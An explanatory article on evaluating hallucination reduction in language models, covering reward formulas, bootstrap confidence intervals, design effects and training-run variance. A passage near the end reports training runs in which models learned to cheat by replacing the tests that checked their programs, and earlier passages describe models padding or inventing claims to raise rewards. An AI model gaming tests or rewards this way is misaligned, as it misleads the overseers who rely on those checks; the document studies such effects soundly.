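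All four changes reduce hallucinations per answer by at least a third. Measuring hallucinations per claim shows when a model is only writing less, but this rate also improves when a model refuses hard prompts. Counting true claims per prompt, with refusals as zero, detects both. It does not detect vagueness, because "he studied at a university" counts as one true claim, just as naming the university would. To detect vagueness, someone has to compare whole answers and decide which is more specific and useful.

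When Chen, Kulikov and colleagues rewarded only the share of claims that were true, the model wrote shorter and less detailed answers. Rewarding detail as well allowed the model to pad its answers. In one of their early experiments, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

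Their final reward for a well-formed answer has three parts:

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,W$$

$F$ is the number of true claims and $T$ is the total number of claims, so the first part is very nearly the share of claims that are true. The second part rewards detail. $W$ is 1 if a language model prefers the answer over a reference model's answer and 0 otherwise, which discourages irrelevant padding. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the balance between the parts.

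An answer with 12 claims, all true, scores 0.92 on the first part of the reward, while one with 60 claims, 45 of them true, scores 0.74. The detail part, using natural logarithms, adds 2.56λ to the short answer's score and 3.83λ to the long one's, so the long answer scores higher overall if λ is above about 0.15. Only true claims earn the detail reward. In the biography experiment by Wong and colleagues, every claim counted as detail, and the model learned to invent claims.

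Across six sets of prompts for long answers, the trained model's hallucination rate fell by 23.1 percentage points on average while the number of true claims rose by 23 per cent, so the model had not simply learned to say less. A language-model judge preferred its answers to the base model's slightly more than half the time.

Chen, Asai and colleagues used a much blunter reward, which was 1 if the verifier found no contradiction anywhere in the answer and 0 otherwise. This seems to encourage very short answers, and the model did produce them when the penalty for moving away from the base model was too weak. With a suitable penalty, the average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This is close to the last row of the table. By subtraction, false claims per biography fell from 21.2 to 5.0, a relative reduction of 76 per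 cent. The reported hallucination rate for biographies fell from 76.2 to 45.8 per cent, a relative reduction of only 40 per cent, so the improvement looks nearly twice as large when measured by false claims per biography.

The trained model's refusals were selective. On PopQA, a set of short factual questions, it replied "I don't know" 55 per cent of the time. If it had refused at random, its accuracy on the questions it attempted would have stayed at 22 per cent, but it rose to 40. The published rates imply that correct answers fell only from about 20 to 18 per cent of all questions, so nearly all the extra refusals replaced wrong answers. When the prompt required an answer, accuracy was about 20 per cent both before and after training, so the model had not lost the knowledge.

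Chen, Asai and colleagues found a side-effect in a comparison run that counting claims would not have revealed. When they trained with VeriScore as the reward, the long-form hallucination rate fell to 40.6 per cent, nearly as low as with their own method. But the model's answers became more superficial, and its score on AlpacaEval, where a language model compares answers to general requests, dropped from 54.7 to 42.2. With the all-or-nothing reward, the score was 53.9. They stopped training if the score on any of their general benchmarks fell by more than 10 per cent, so those benchmarks affected which model was chosen and are not a fully independent check on it.

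### The checks in *Features as Rewards*

In *Features as Rewards*, answers averaged 63.6 claims before training and 63.4 after, so brevity cannot explain the 10 per cent reduction. With inserted corrections, the average was 59.1. Some of those claims may come from the corrections, so the rest of the answer may have shrunk by more than the drop in the average. The corrections also count towards the answer's length limit.

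Subtracting the hallucinations leaves 46.0 other claims per answer for the base model, 47.6 for the trained model and 49.5 with inserted corrections. These counts include both true and undecidable claims, which the published test results don't separate. Without inserted corrections, the trained model made about 1.8 fewer hallucinations per answer than the base model, but if it made 1.8 more undecidable claims, the number of true claims did not rise.

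The trained model won 50.9 per cent of the time when Gemini compared the two models' answers, so a severe loss of quality is unlikely. However, each verdict combined accuracy, completeness, clarity and specificity into a single preference, so better accuracy could hide a small loss of detail. The comparison also used the same judge that supplied the training labels, and the answers contained no inserted corrections. No equivalent test covers the system that achieved the 58 per cent reduction.

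Prasad and colleagues also measured how much training changed the model's probabilities for each token. By their published averages, the change was about 24 to 31 per cent larger on unsupported claims than on supported ones, though the paper's text gives 10 to 20 per cent. They take this as a sign that training mainly affected hallucinations. A simpler explanation is also possible. A model is usually less certain of the next token when it is inventing details, so almost any further training would shift its probabilities more on those tokens.

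The fall on MMLU from 69.2 to 67.2 is unlikely to be chance if the evaluation used all of the benchmark's roughly 14,000 questions. The other benchmark scores were stable, but some of those tests may have been too insensitive to detect damage. In this evaluation, the original Gemma scored 23.3 on the mathematics benchmark MATH and 55.4 on the reasoning benchmark BBH, while Google reported 83.8 and 85.7. Prasad and colleagues suggest that differences in prompting, answer extraction and scoring may explain the gaps. If the software missed most of the correct answers, a stable score is weak evidence that the model's mathematics and reasoning were unharmed.

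## How is a bootstrap confidence interval over prompts computed?

With the same models and judge, Prasad and colleagues would have measured a slightly different reduction on another 999 prompts. A confidence interval gives a range for the reduction in the whole population of prompts. If a team repeated its test on many fresh samples of prompts and computed a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of those intervals would contain the true reduction.

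Collecting many new test sets would cost too much, so the bootstrap simulates them by resampling the prompts the team has already tested. Each simulated set is drawn at random with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. The team recomputes the hallucination reduction for each set, and the spread of the results estimates how much the reduction would vary between real test sets.

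### Why redraw prompts and not claims?

The base model's answers to the 999 prompts contain about 63,500 claims, but these are not independent pieces of evidence, because claims in the same answer share a subject and build on one another. If the model knows little about a court case, most of what it writes about the case is doubtful. Once Gemma has invented Macomber Industries, anything it adds about the company's products or shareholders will be false too. The sixtieth claim in an answer therefore adds less information than the first claim in a new answer.

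Suppose each answer has $m$ claims, the verdict on each claim has variance $\sigma^2$, and the verdicts on any two claims in the same answer have a correlation of $r$. The number of hallucinations in an answer then has a variance of $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)r\sigma^2$. If the claims were independent, only the first term would remain. Dividing the full variance by that term gives

$$1 + (m-1)\,r$$

Survey statisticians call this the design effect. With 64 claims per answer and $r = 0.05$, it is 1 + 63 × 0.05 = 4.15. The width of an interval grows with the square root of the variance, so the correct interval is about 2.04 times as wide as one that treats the claims as independent. For the base model's rate of 27.6 per cent, the correction increases the margin of error from 0.35 to 0.71 percentage points on either side.

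| Correlation within an answer | Design effect | Interval widens by a factor of | Independent claims that 64 are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 1.63 | 1.28 | 39 |
| 0.05 | 4.15 | 2.04 | 15 |
| 0.10 | 7.30 | 2.70 | 9 |
| 1 | 64 | 8 | 1 |

The correlation of 0.05 is only an assumption, but other evaluations show that the effect can be large. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compared standard errors with and without an adjustment for related questions, using Anthropic's models. (A standard error is the standard deviation an estimate would have over repeated samples.) The adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the unadjusted one on DROP, which has many questions about each passage of text, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which repeats each maths question in several languages. It was 1.10 times on RACE-H, a reading test with only three or four questions per passage.

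In *What Proves You Wrong*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared bootstrap confidence intervals from redrawing whole groups with those from redrawing single items. They gave four models the same 200 small collections of research papers and asked each model to propose an experiment. A judge compared the proposals in pairs, six per collection and 1,200 in all. Redrawing whole collections instead of single pairs widened the confidence intervals for the models' ratings by 11 to 27 per cent. The gaps between the models were large enough that their ranking was the same in all 10,000 redraws with either method. By a rough calculation, the widening corresponds to correlations of 0.05 to 0.12 between pairs from the same collection. With 64 items per group instead of six, correlations of that size would double or triple the width.

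The design effect of 4.15 applies to the hallucination rate of a single model. In a comparison, some of a prompt's difficulty affects both models and cancels out, so the right correction for the reduction may be different. Redrawing whole prompts removes the need to know the correlation between claims in the same answer, because those claims are always drawn together.

### The procedure

1. For each held-out prompt, record the number of hallucinations in the base model's answer and in the trained model's answer as a pair.
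2. Draw $n$ prompts at random with replacement, where $n$ is the number of prompts in the test set. Take both counts for each prompt drawn.
3. Add up the base counts and the trained counts, and calculate one minus the trained total divided by the base total.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 10,000 reductions.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of these reductions as the ends of the 95 per cent interval.

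The table shows one draw from a made-up test set of five prompts. The draw contains prompts 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5.

| Prompt | Base model | Trained model | Times drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 16 | 12 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 22 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Total in the test set | 80 | 72 | |
| Total in this draw | 86 | 74 | |

The measured reduction is 10 per cent (1 − 72/80). In this draw it is higher, at 14.0 per cent (1 − 74/86), because prompt 3, which improved most, counts twice and prompt 2, which did not improve, is left out. A draw of prompts 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5 leaves out prompt 3 and gives a reduction of 5.4 per cent.

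With five prompts there are just 3,125 possible draws (5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5), so it is possible to work through them all. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are 3.1 and 17.6 per cent. A real test set has far too many possible draws for this, but a random 10,000 of them are enough. In Python, the whole calculation takes a few lines:

```python
import numpy as np

base = np.array([20, 10, 16, 24, 10])
trained = np.array([18, 10, 12, 22, 10])

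rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
n = len(base)
draws = rng.integers(0, n, size=(10_000, n))
reductions = 1 - trained[draws].sum(axis=1) / base[draws].sum(axis=1)
print(np.percentile(reductions, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The bootstrap keeps every answer fixed and changes only how often each one counts, so neither the models nor the judge has to run again. The calculation takes seconds on a laptop. *MisleadQA* (2026), a study of how misleading text affects models' answers, uses the same method.

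More redraws make the percentiles more exact, but they do not add data. Suppose the redrawn reductions follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 redraws, each end of the interval varies by chance by about 0.13 points from one run to the next. With 10,000 redraws this falls to 0.04 points, and with a million to 0.004. The interval stays about 5.9 points wide because every redraw reuses the same prompts, and only testing more prompts would narrow it.

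### Keeping each pair together

The code uses the same draws for both models, which keeps each prompt's two counts together. If it drew separately for each model, the base model might get prompts 1, 3, 3, 4 and 5, with 86 hallucinations, while the trained model got prompts 2, 2, 3, 5 and 5, with 52. The reduction would appear to be 40 per cent, mostly because the trained model had easier prompts.

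In the five-prompt example, the two models' counts have a correlation of 0.97. The standard error of the reduction is 3.9 percentage points if the bootstrap resamples each prompt's two counts together and about 22 points if it resamples them separately. Real counts vary more from one answer to the next, so pairing will usually reduce the standard error less, but it takes no extra work.

Miller gives the general rule for the difference between two models' average scores. If the scores vary equally and have a correlation of $\rho$, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the variance. (His worked example puts the saving at a third, but his own formula gives a half.)

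A related mistake is to compute a separate interval for each model and check whether they overlap. Both intervals include the variation in difficulty between prompts, which affects both models, so they can overlap heavily even when the trained model does better on almost every prompt.

If a study compares several models, it should use the same bootstrap draws of prompts for all of them. *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests how well models recognise attempts at manipulation, does this for every comparison. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) keeps pairs together for some results but draws separately when comparing two phrasings of a request, on the grounds that the answers differ. That is not a good reason to give up pairing, which helps because the question is the same. A base model and a trained model also give different answers.

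### A ratio of totals

The reductions for the five prompts are 10, 0, 25, 8.3 and 0 per cent. Their simple average is 8.7 per cent, but the ratio of totals is 10 per cent because it weights each prompt by its share of the base model's hallucinations. Prompt 4 has 24 of the 80 hallucinations, so it counts more than twice as much as prompt 2, which has 10.

*Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) discusses the same choice for a measure of how unpredictable a model's text is, and uses both a ratio of totals and an average of per-answer rates, for different purposes. For hallucinations, the ratio of totals is the natural choice because it estimates how many fewer false claims readers will meet overall, and prompts on which both models made few mistakes have little effect on it.

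The team must therefore recompute the ratio from the totals in each redraw, and do the same for more complicated measures. For the reduction in hallucinations per claim, it keeps each prompt's hallucination and claim counts for both models. For the 58 per cent reduction in *Features as Rewards*, it would keep each prompt's counts of hallucinations, false alarms, fixes and retractions, add them up in every redraw and apply the full formula. The published figure is still calculated from the original prompts, not by averaging the redraws.

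The ratio is undefined if the base model made no mistakes on the prompts drawn. This practically never happens with hundreds of prompts that ask for specific details, but it can happen in a small subgroup where hallucinations are rare. *Beyond Detection* and *MisleadQA* leave out such draws when computing the interval. A team that does the same should report how many it dropped, because the remaining draws are no longer a random selection.

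### Several answers, fixed domains and shared subjects

If each model answers every prompt several times, the team should average the counts for each prompt before resampling prompts. For example, *Features as Rewards* used three runs, and treating them as 2,997 separate prompts could make the interval too narrow by a factor of up to the square root of three, about 1.7.

Extra answers do make the estimate more precise, but only up to a point. Write $V$ for the variance between prompts, $W$ for the average variance between answers to the same prompt, and $K$ for the number of answers. The variance of the mean score over $n$ prompts is then

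$$\frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{W}{K}\right)$$

In Miller's example, each answer is either right or wrong, and the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one answer per question, averaging two cuts the variance of the mean score by a third, and averaging four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest of the variance comes from the choice of questions.

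Some studies redraw at two levels. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) redraws 53 groups of results, then the cases within each group. When each prompt has several answers, redrawing the answers within each prompt is unnecessary. The prompt averages already vary partly because the answers are random, so redrawing the answers too would count that randomness twice.

The redraws should also match how the team chose its prompts. The test set in *Features as Rewards* was designed to have 250 law prompts, but in a plain bootstrap that number would usually range from about 223 to 277. It is better to redraw 250 law prompts from the law prompts, do the same for the other domains, and then add up the totals. The two methods differ little if training helped about equally in every domain, but otherwise the plain interval will be slightly too wide.

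Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, shows that the mix of prompts can greatly affect how often a confidence interval contains the score it is meant to estimate. He repeatedly drew test sets from MATH-500, a collection of maths problems, and checked whether an ordinary 95 per cent interval contained the score on the whole pool. When the mix of subjects and difficulty levels varied between test sets, only 58 per cent of the intervals did. When he fixed the mix, 99 per cent did, so the intervals were wider than necessary.

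Prompts about the same subject should also be resampled together. If the held-out set contains several questions about each subject, the team should draw whole subject groups with replacement and include every prompt in each group drawn. *Understanding Errors in LLM-Based Question Answering over Imperfect Tables* (2026) does this for 154 test items by resampling the 24 tables they are based on. If the groups differ in size, the number of prompts will vary between resamples, but this is not a problem for a ratio of totals.

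The design effect formula also applies at this level. Suppose 1,000 held-out prompts consist of 20 questions on each of 50 topics, and results for two questions on the same topic have a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so the interval should be 1.7 times as wide as one that treats the prompts as independent.

Qiu tested the formula on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that creates many versions of each maths problem by changing details such as names and numbers. Across test sets of 100 problems, a model's score had a standard deviation of 2.65 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.24 points when ten templates supplied ten versions each. On a held-out part of the data, the second standard deviation was 3.52 times the first, while the formula predicted 2.77 times. The prediction was too low because each test set with 100 templates included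 a large share of the available templates, which made the scores unusually stable. Correcting for this raised the prediction to 3.49. The correction is unnecessary if the test prompts are a tiny part of the population.

### Calculating the interval without redraws

Miller argues that bootstrapping is unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, because a formula gives the standard error directly. His formula for two models that answer the same questions, with questions in related groups, can be written as

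$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(d_i-\bar d)\Big)^2}$$

Here $d_i$ is the difference between the two models' counts on prompt $i$, $\bar d$ is the average difference, and $c$ indexes the subject groups. Using differences accounts for the pairing. Summing the deviations within each group before squaring accounts for the correlation, because deviations in the same direction add up while those in opposite directions cancel.

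In the five-prompt example, the differences are 2, 0, 4, 2 and 0, with an average of 1.6. If every prompt has its own subject, the formula gives a standard error of 0.67. The usual formula for unrelated prompts gives 0.75 because it divides by $n(n-1)$ instead of $n^2$, a difference that becomes negligible in large samples. If prompts 1 and 3 share a subject, the formula adds their deviations from the average (0.4 and 2.4) before squaring, which raises the standard error from 0.67 to 0.72.

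This is the standard error of the difference in hallucinations per answer. A relative reduction is a ratio, so it needs an approximation called the delta method, which treats the ratio as a straight line near its measured value. For unrelated prompts, the result is

$$\mathrm{SE}(R) = \frac{1}{\bar b}\sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \big(t_i - (1-R)\,b_i\big)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

where $b_i$ and $t_i$ are the base and trained counts, $\bar b$ is the average base count and $R$ is the measured reduction. Each term in the sum compares a prompt's trained count with the count it would have if it had improved by exactly the overall percentage. For the five prompts these gaps are 0, 1, −2.4, 0.4 and 1, and the standard error is 3.9 percentage points. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 2.3 to 17.7 per cent, close to the bootstrap's 3.1 to 17.6.

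The formula is a good check on the bootstrap code, since a large difference between their results on hundreds of prompts usually means there is a bug. The bootstrap is easier to adapt when the measure is complicated, as in *Features as Rewards*, or when the team redraws subject groups within fixed domains.

### Percentile or bias-corrected?

The percentile interval works best when the redrawn reductions are spread symmetrically around the measured one. If they are lopsided, a bias-corrected interval takes different percentiles. It starts from the share of redraws below the measured reduction and converts this share to a position $z_0$ on the standard normal curve. The ends of the interval are then the percentiles

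$$\Phi(2z_0 - 1.96) \quad\text{and}\quad \Phi(2z_0 + 1.96)$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal curve's cumulative probability. If exactly half of the redraws fall below the measured reduction, $z_0$ is zero and these are the usual 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. If 54 per cent fall below it, $z_0$ is 0.10 and they become the 3.9th and 98.5th.

A more refined version, known as BCa (bias-corrected and accelerated), also allows for a standard error that changes with the size of the reduction. It estimates this by leaving out each prompt in turn. Applying four methods to the five-prompt example gives these intervals:

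| Method | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|
| Percentile bootstrap | 3.1% to 17.6% |
| BCa bootstrap | 5.1% to 21.4% |
| Standard error × 1.96 | 2.3% to 17.7% |
| Standard error × 2.78 | −0.9% to 20.9% |

The last row replaces 1.96 with the Student's *t* value for five observations, which allows for uncertainty in the standard error when the sample is small. This is the only interval that includes zero. No bootstrap interval could include zero here, because none of the five prompts got worse, so no redraw can produce a negative reduction. The bias correction moves the lower end further from zero. It adjusts for the skew that prompt 3 causes, but not for having only five prompts.

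With hundreds of unrelated prompts, the interval methods usually agree closely, and the percentile interval is adequate. If they disagree noticeably, a few prompts are probably dominating the totals, and the team should look at those prompts before choosing an interval. The team should also choose the method before seeing the results, so that it cannot pick the one that gives the most favourable result.

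### When there are too few prompts

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested common confidence intervals on simulated evaluations with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. They set the true scores themselves, so they could count how often each interval contained the true score. The standard 95 per cent interval adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, a method justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). With 100 independent questions, it contained the true score only 92.5 per cent of the time. It did worse with fewer questions, and the percentile bootstrap interval was also too narrow.

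The problem persisted in simulations of paired comparisons and of related questions. It also affected the bootstrap for the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and, like a relative reduction, is not a simple average. For single scores on right-or-wrong questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, or a Bayesian interval, which updates a prior assumption about the score with the data. The Bayesian intervals had an advantage in the main simulations because the data came from the kind of model they assume, but they generally did at least as well as the standard intervals even when their assumptions about the scores were wrong.

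These recommendations do not directly apply to counts of hallucinations, which can take many values and vary widely between prompts. A Bayesian interval for a relative reduction would need a model of how the two counts vary together. In their paper's title, Bowyer and colleagues advise against using the standard interval with fewer than "a few hundred" data points, but they decline to give a number of questions above which it is safe, because that number depends on the data.

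When prompts come in groups, the number of groups matters more than the number of prompts. Qiu measured how often a nominal 95 per cent interval from a test set of 100 maths problems contained the model's score on the whole pool. The table shows the results.

| Templates × versions of each | Treating problems as independent | Redrawing whole templates |
|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 92% | 97% |
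| 20 × 5 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 51% | 85% |

Redrawing whole templates always performed about as well as the alternative or better, but with only ten templates its intervals still missed the true value three times as often as they should. Qiu found the same pattern for programming tasks grouped by software project. When projects were redrawn, the intervals contained the true value 82 per cent of the time with four projects, 53 per cent with two and never with one, because redrawing a single project always produces the same result. Redrawing the four domains in *Features as Rewards* would likewise give little information about how the reduction varies across domains.

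Rare events make small samples even less reliable. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tests whether models behave differently when a prompt looks like an evaluation. One analysis covers 1,680 answers to only 20 items, with 84 answers per item. For a rare kind of harmful answer, the standard formula gave a p-value of 0.025, below the usual 0.05 significance threshold, while the bootstrap gave 0.18. A few of the bootstrap redraws contained almost no variation in harmful answers, which made their standard errors very unstable. The paper relies mainly on the standard formula, but that is also an approximation with only 20 items.

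A team with few groups can sometimes estimate the correlation within groups from other data. Qiu estimated the correlation within templates from separate maths problems and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect. For test sets with 10 to 50 templates, this raised the intervals' success rate to between 93 and 98 per cent. Qiu recommends that the separate data contain at least 15 groups. The correlation may also differ between models, so an estimate from an earlier model is only a starting point.

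## What does the interval leave out, and what should be reported?

A bootstrap over prompts simulates repeating the test on other prompts with the same models and judge. If someone repeated the whole study, other things would change too, and the interval accounts for only some of them.

| Source of variation | What changes in a repeat | Does an interval over prompts include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Other prompts from the same population | Yes |
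| Sampled answers | New answers from the same models | Yes |
| Judge noise | Verdicts that differ when the same judge checks the same claim again | Yes |
| Training run | A new model trained by the same method | No |
| Judge bias | A judge with different systematic errors | No |
| Change of domain | Prompts on other subjects or of another kind | No |

The interval includes chance variation in the model's answers and in the judge's grading, because both add to the spread between the per-prompt counts that the bootstrap redraws. For example, an unusually bad answer or a misread source changes the count for that prompt. This works only if such errors are independent across prompts. If the judge's search tool works badly for a day, it affects every answer graded that day, and the interval will not include that shared error.

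Miller advises against removing the variation in sampled answers by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model always choose its most likely next word. If a model's chance of being right on yes-or-no questions is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions is 1/12 at the normal temperature. The randomness of single answers adds 1/6, which a team can reduce by asking each question several times. At temperature zero, the model is always right or always wrong on a given question, so the variance between questions triples to 1/4. The total is the same as before, but repeating the questions no longer reduces it. The team would also be testing a model that behaves differently from the one people use.

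Testing more prompts narrows the interval but doesn't reduce judge bias, so a larger test can make a wrong result look more certain. For example, a judge might measure a 14.3 per cent reduction only because training has made false claims harder for it to detect, when the true reduction is zero. The interval might run from 11.5 to 17.1 per cent with 999 prompts, and from 13.4 to 15.2 per cent with 10,000. Both intervals exclude zero.

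The judge's accuracy needs to be measured separately and given its own interval. In a blinded check by Wong and colleagues, people agreed with the judge on 88.5 per cent of 139 claims from 25 biographies. Resampling whole biographies gave a 95 per cent interval of 82.8 to 93.5 per cent.

### What the three seeds show

Prasad and colleagues publish results for three random seeds. These are the average numbers of hallucinations per answer when the models write on their own, without inserted corrections:

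| Seed | Base model | Trained model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 17.46 | 15.65 | 10.4% |
| 84 | 17.62 | 15.81 | 10.3% |
| 168 | 17.52 | 15.87 | 9.4% |

These three results appear to come from a single trained model, with the seeds controlling the random choices it makes while it writes. The paper describes the column only as "Random seed", but the same seeds also label the results for untrained Gemma, where there is no training to repeat, and the paper never mentions a second run of the reinforcement learning. If so, the results don't show that the method reliably produces a reduction of about 10 per cent when the training is repeated.

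The repair results support this reading. The paper evaluates nine stages of training, starting with untrained Gemma. When the model wrote one candidate for each flagged claim, seed 84 gave the lowest share of fixed claims at all nine stages. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to keep the order that the seeds had before training. When the fully trained model wrote 32 candidates and the probes chose among them, seed 84 no longer did worse. A single trained model is the simpler explanation, but these results don't prove it, because a training run and its evaluation could share a seed.

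The results also suggest that the random choices were not independent. With each seed, the probes wrongly flagged almost 1,200 true claims. Untrained Gemma, writing one candidate for each claim, left 29 per cent of them alone with seed 42 and 43 per cent with seed 84. Independent draws would almost never produce such a large gap. The software may have restarted from the same seed for every request, so that all the interventions used the same random numbers. An interval over prompts would miss this variation. Giving each prompt its own seed avoids the problem.

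The three reductions have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, so the standard error of their average is 0.3 points. This small error reflects only how much the average would vary if the same two models answered the same 999 prompts again. It doesn't account for variation across other prompts or training runs.

### How many prompts are enough?

Prasad and colleagues do not publish the counts for each prompt, so readers cannot compute an interval over prompts for the 10 per cent reduction. A rough estimate is still possible from the delta-method formula, with an assumed standard deviation $s$ for the paired residuals, the gaps between each prompt's trained count and the count that the overall percentage predicts. If the base model averages $b$ hallucinations per answer and there are $n$ unrelated prompts, the standard error of the reduction is

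$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{b\sqrt{n}}$$

With $b = 17.5$, $n = 999$ and an assumed $s$ of 8, the standard error is 1.45 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval around a 10 per cent reduction then runs from about 7 to 13 per cent. With 100 prompts, it would run from about 1 to 19 per cent.

| Prompts | 95 per cent interval around 10 per cent | Smallest reduction the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
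| 100 | 1.0% to 19.0% | 12.8% |
| 250 | 4.3% to 15.7% | 8.1% |
| 500 | 6.0% to 14.0% | 5.7% |
| 999 | 7.2% to 12.8% | 4.1% |
| 2,000 | 8.0% to 12.0% | 2.9% |
| 4,000 | 8.6% to 11.4% | 2.0% |

The last column uses a formula Miller gives for planning evaluations. "Usually" means the interval would exclude zero in 80 per cent of repeated tests. This requires a true reduction of at least 2.8 standard errors, the sum of 1.96 for the 95 per cent interval and 0.84 for the 80 per cent chance.

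An interval of 1 to 19 per cent only narrowly excludes zero. If the true reduction is 10 per cent, the interval from a new test on another 100 prompts would exclude zero only about 59 per cent of the time, so a team running that test could well miss a real improvement.

These figures all depend on the assumed spread of 8. If the true spread is 16, the team needs four times as many prompts for the same precision, and if it is 4, a quarter as many. The development prompts give a good estimate of the spread before the final test. If the prompts come in groups about the same subject, the team should also multiply the required number by the design effect.

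Miller's own example requires a similar number of questions. Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points between two models takes 969 under his assumptions, and he suggests that new evaluations contain at least 1,000.

Collecting several answers to each prompt can partly make up for a small test. In another of Miller's examples, with 198 questions, collecting ten answers per question instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The benefit is that large only because most of the variance in his example comes from the randomness of single answers. Where prompts differ greatly in how much the model improves on them, the money is better spent on new prompts.

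### Would another training run give the same reduction?

In the experiments by Wong and colleagues, by contrast, the ten seeds are ten separate training runs, which differ in the order of the training data and the random numbers used by the software. They report the average of the ten runs with its standard error. After training without a monitor, the correctness of the biographies averaged 0.11, with a standard error of 0.01. This standard error reflects variation between training runs, which a bootstrap over prompts leaves out. However, every run was tested on the same 373 people, so it does not reflect the choice of people, which a bootstrap over prompts does cover.

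Training runs with identical settings can produce very different models. In one experiment, the model wrote programs and could cheat by replacing the tests that checked them. On an easier set of problems, six of the ten runs ended with a model that cheated and four did not. A team that trained once could have reported either outcome as the effect of its method. If the chance of cheating is 60 per cent, even three runs would all have the same outcome 28 per cent of the time. Hallucination rates may vary more smoothly than this all-or-nothing behaviour, but that has to be measured.

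The obvious reason for training only once is the computing time it takes. Each run by Wong and colleagues took 8 to 12 hours on one graphics processor. In *Features as Rewards*, computing the rewards for the first 300 steps alone took 12.4 hours on 128 processors, or about 1,590 processor-hours.

Whether more training runs are necessary depends on the claim. An interval over prompts is enough for someone deciding whether to use a particular trained model, but someone deciding whether to train another model by the same method needs to know how much results vary between runs. In a study like *Features as Rewards*, a full repeat would also mean fitting the probes again.

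When there are enough runs, the bootstrap can redraw at two levels:

1. Draw training runs with replacement, as many as there are.
2. Draw prompts with replacement, and use this one list for every run drawn.
3. For each prompt drawn, average the hallucination counts of the drawn runs.
4. Add up these averages and the base model's counts, and calculate the reduction.
5. Repeat 10,000 times and take the percentiles as before.

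If `trained` has a row for each run and a column for each prompt, one redraw looks like this:

```python
runs = rng.integers(0, n_runs, size=n_runs)
prompts = rng.integers(0, n, size=n)
counts = trained[np.ix_(runs, prompts)].mean(axis=0)
reduction = 1 - counts.sum() / base[prompts].sum()
```

Step 2 draws one list for all the runs because they all answered the same prompts. Drawing a separate list for each run would treat ten runs on 999 prompts as if they had answered 9,990 different prompts, making the interval too narrow. The two-level method, however, counts the randomness of single answers more than once, which makes the interval slightly too wide.

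*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* redraws people and then each person's own questions, because the 53 people who ran its experiments had overlapping but not identical sets of questions. The paper acknowledges that this does not fully account for the questions they shared. Redrawing people as well as questions can make the interval much wider. For a small model on competition mathematics, the correlation between how consistently the model answered and whether its most common answer was right was 0.47. Redrawing only questions gave an interval of 0.38 to 0.54, while redrawing people as well gave 0.25 to 0.64.

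For a reduction averaged over $M$ runs, the variance is roughly

$$\frac{V_{\text{run}}}{M} + \mathrm{SE}^2$$

where $V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance of the true reduction between runs and $\mathrm{SE}$ is the standard error from the choice of prompts. Suppose the reduction has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between runs, and use the same assumed spread between prompts as before.

| Training runs | Prompts | Margin of error at 95 per cent |
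|---|---|---|
| 1 | 999 | ±4.8 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | ±4.0 points |
| 3 | 999 | ±3.6 points |
| 10 | 999 | ±3.1 points |

Under these assumptions, two extra runs improve the estimate more than 9,000 extra prompts would. But a team with only one run cannot calculate the ±4.8, because it cannot estimate how much results vary between runs. It would report ±2.8, which is correct only for the particular model it trained.

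Three runs give a poor estimate of the standard deviation between runs. If the variation is normally distributed, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the measured one. With ten runs, the range is about 0.7 to 1.8 times.

A bootstrap over only a few runs understates the uncertainty between runs. Suppose three runs give reductions of 9, 10 and 11 per cent. Every resample has an average between 9 and 11, so the bootstrap interval can be no wider than 9 to 11 per cent. An interval based on Student's *t* is 7.5 to 12.5 per cent. With so few runs, it is better to report each run's reduction with its own interval over prompts, without claiming to have measured how much the method varies.

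### Prompts that drop out

A published average can also leave out some of the test prompts, as may have happened in *Features as Rewards* when calls to Gemini failed. Prasad and colleagues don't say whether the averages for the two models come from the same prompts. The training data lost about 9 per cent of its answers. If the test lost prompts at the same rate, about 90 of the 999 would be missing.

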